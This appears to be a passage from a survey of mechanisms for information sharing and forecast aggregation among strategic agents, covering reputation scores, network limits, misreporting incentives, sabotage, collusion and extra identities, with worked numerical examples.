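Some agents don't lie but would prefer to keep their information to themselves. Yu and colleagues give them a reason to share by using a reputation score that tracks how often each agent shares. Partners are more likely to share later with an agent that has a good score. Each time two agents meet, an agent's new score is 95% of the old one, plus 0.05 if the agent shared.

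An agent shares if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{\chi}{\theta}$$

where $b$ is the reduction in its own squared error that it expects from the partner's estimate, $c$ is the cost of sending its own estimate, and $\theta$ is the partner's reputation. The constant $\chi$ depends on how much the agent values the future and is about 1.2 in the simulations. The expected benefit must therefore be 1.2 times the cost for a partner with a perfect reputation, 2.4 times for one with 0.5 and 12 times for one with 0.1. Reputations cannot fall below 0.1. Without this floor, a long period of silence would bring them down to almost zero and sharing would never restart.

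Yu and colleagues simulated 20 agents estimating ten unknown numbers, and measured the sum of all agents' squared errors and sending costs. When the sending cost was low, agents that followed the reputation rule did as well as agents that always shared. When it was high, they did as well as agents that never shared, and better than agents that always shared. At intermediate costs, they did somewhat worse than the better of these two policies. Agents also share less often as their estimates improve, because they have less left to learn from a partner.

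Pairwise exchange works only if both agents have something to gain. In *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013) give each agent a rating that affects its exchanges with all its neighbours. An agent that helps one neighbour gets more information from all of them, so it may help a neighbour with nothing to offer in return. A tamper-proof module attached to each agent updates the ratings and recommends how much to share.

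The shape of the network limits what such rewards can achieve. In one of their examples, four agents form either a ring or a star, and the best total benefit is 4 in both cases. Each agent in the ring gains 1, but the agent at the centre of the star has to send a full unit of information to each of the other three, at a cost of 3, and receives information worth only 2. Threatening to cut off its access would not persuade it to do this, because it would be better off without access.

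### When agents want something else

These methods assume that agents care only about weight, accuracy, payment or costs, but real forecasters may have other motives. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain.

Under the share rule of Freeman and colleagues, a lie of this size is cheap. If an expert reports $d$ more than it believes, its expected squared error rises by $d^2$, so its expected share falls by

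$$\eta\,\pi\,(1-\pi)\,d^2$$

When $\eta = 0.05$, an expert with a 30% share who lies by 20 percentage points loses 0.04 percentage points of its share and moves the fused forecast by 6 points. For small lies, the loss grows with the square of the lie, while the effect on the forecast grows in proportion to it. Any outside gain from moving the forecast, however small, therefore makes some lying worthwhile.

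The penalty is also weakest for the most trusted expert. Suppose an expert is willing to give up 0.005 points of its share to move the fused forecast by one point. It does best by misreporting its forecast by 7 points if its share is 30%, but by 50 points if its share is 90%, because its own loss then makes up most of the average that the rule compares it with. A proper scoring rule removes the motive to lie to gain weight, but an expert that already has a lot of weight can still profit from lying to move the fused forecast.

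Rivals have a similar motive when they share data, since a company may gain if its competitors' estimates are wrong. In the example with 25 agents, a saboteur loses at most 1.6, because it can fall back on its own measurements. The mechanism leaves the saboteur's data in what the others receive, so adding 100 to each of its 20 measurements shifts the average of every other agent's received data by about 4. Clinton and colleagues mention earlier work on data sharing between competitors, but that work allows only a few simple ways of altering the data.

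Agents may also collude. The guarantees ensure only that no agent gains by lying alone, so several may still gain by lying together. Suppose two experts have equal shares, and one believes that rain is 20% likely while the other believes it is 80% likely. If they report honestly, their average squared error is 0.34 whether it rains or not. If they both report 50%, it is 0.25, so under the share rule they are certain to gain share from the other experts. The fused forecast is the same in that round, but the group can no longer learn which of the two is more accurate.

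In the data-sharing mechanism, a large enough coalition can cause honest agents to receive more noise than its own members. If 15 of the 25 agents add the same large amount to their data, an honest agent's average differs from the average of the other agents by 15/24 of that amount, while a colluder's differs by only 10/24. The honest agents then receive about 2.25 times as much noise variance as the colluders.

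Extra names have a more limited effect under the share rule. An expert that divides its share among several names, all sending the same report, keeps the same total share. It gains only if each new name starts with a share of its own.
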